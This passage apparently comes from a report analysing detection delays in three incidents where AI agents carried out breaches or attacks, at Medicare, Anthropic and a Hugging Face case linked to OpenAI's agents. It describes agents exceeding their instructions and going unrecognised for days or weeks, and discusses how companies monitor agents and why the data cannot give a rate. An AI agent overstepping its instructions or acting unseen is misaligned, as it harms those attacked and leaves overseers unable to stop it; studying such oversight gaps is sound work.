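Measuring the Medicare delay up to disclosure would give 84 days, which overstates the time to detection by 10 to 40 days. The Anthropic figure is an upper limit because the company may have detected the breaches well before it announced them. In the Hugging Face case, somebody recognised the attack at least four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. A company that monitors agents needs to know both when an attack was recognised and when it was connected with its agents, since it can't stop an attack it doesn't know its agents are carrying out.

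These delays run from the first harm. The detection latency would also include any earlier weeks in which a faulty test setup already existed.

The incidents show that agents' actions can go unrecognised for days, and probably weeks, at companies with strong reasons to watch them. They cannot show that automation caused the delay, because nobody has compared them with similar intrusions by human security testers, who also sometimes exceed their instructions without anyone noticing right away. Three cases also can't give a rate without knowing how many agent runs took place and how many went wrong.

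The known cases are also right-truncated. Incidents from the same months that take longer to detect are still missing, so the table probably understates the average delay.
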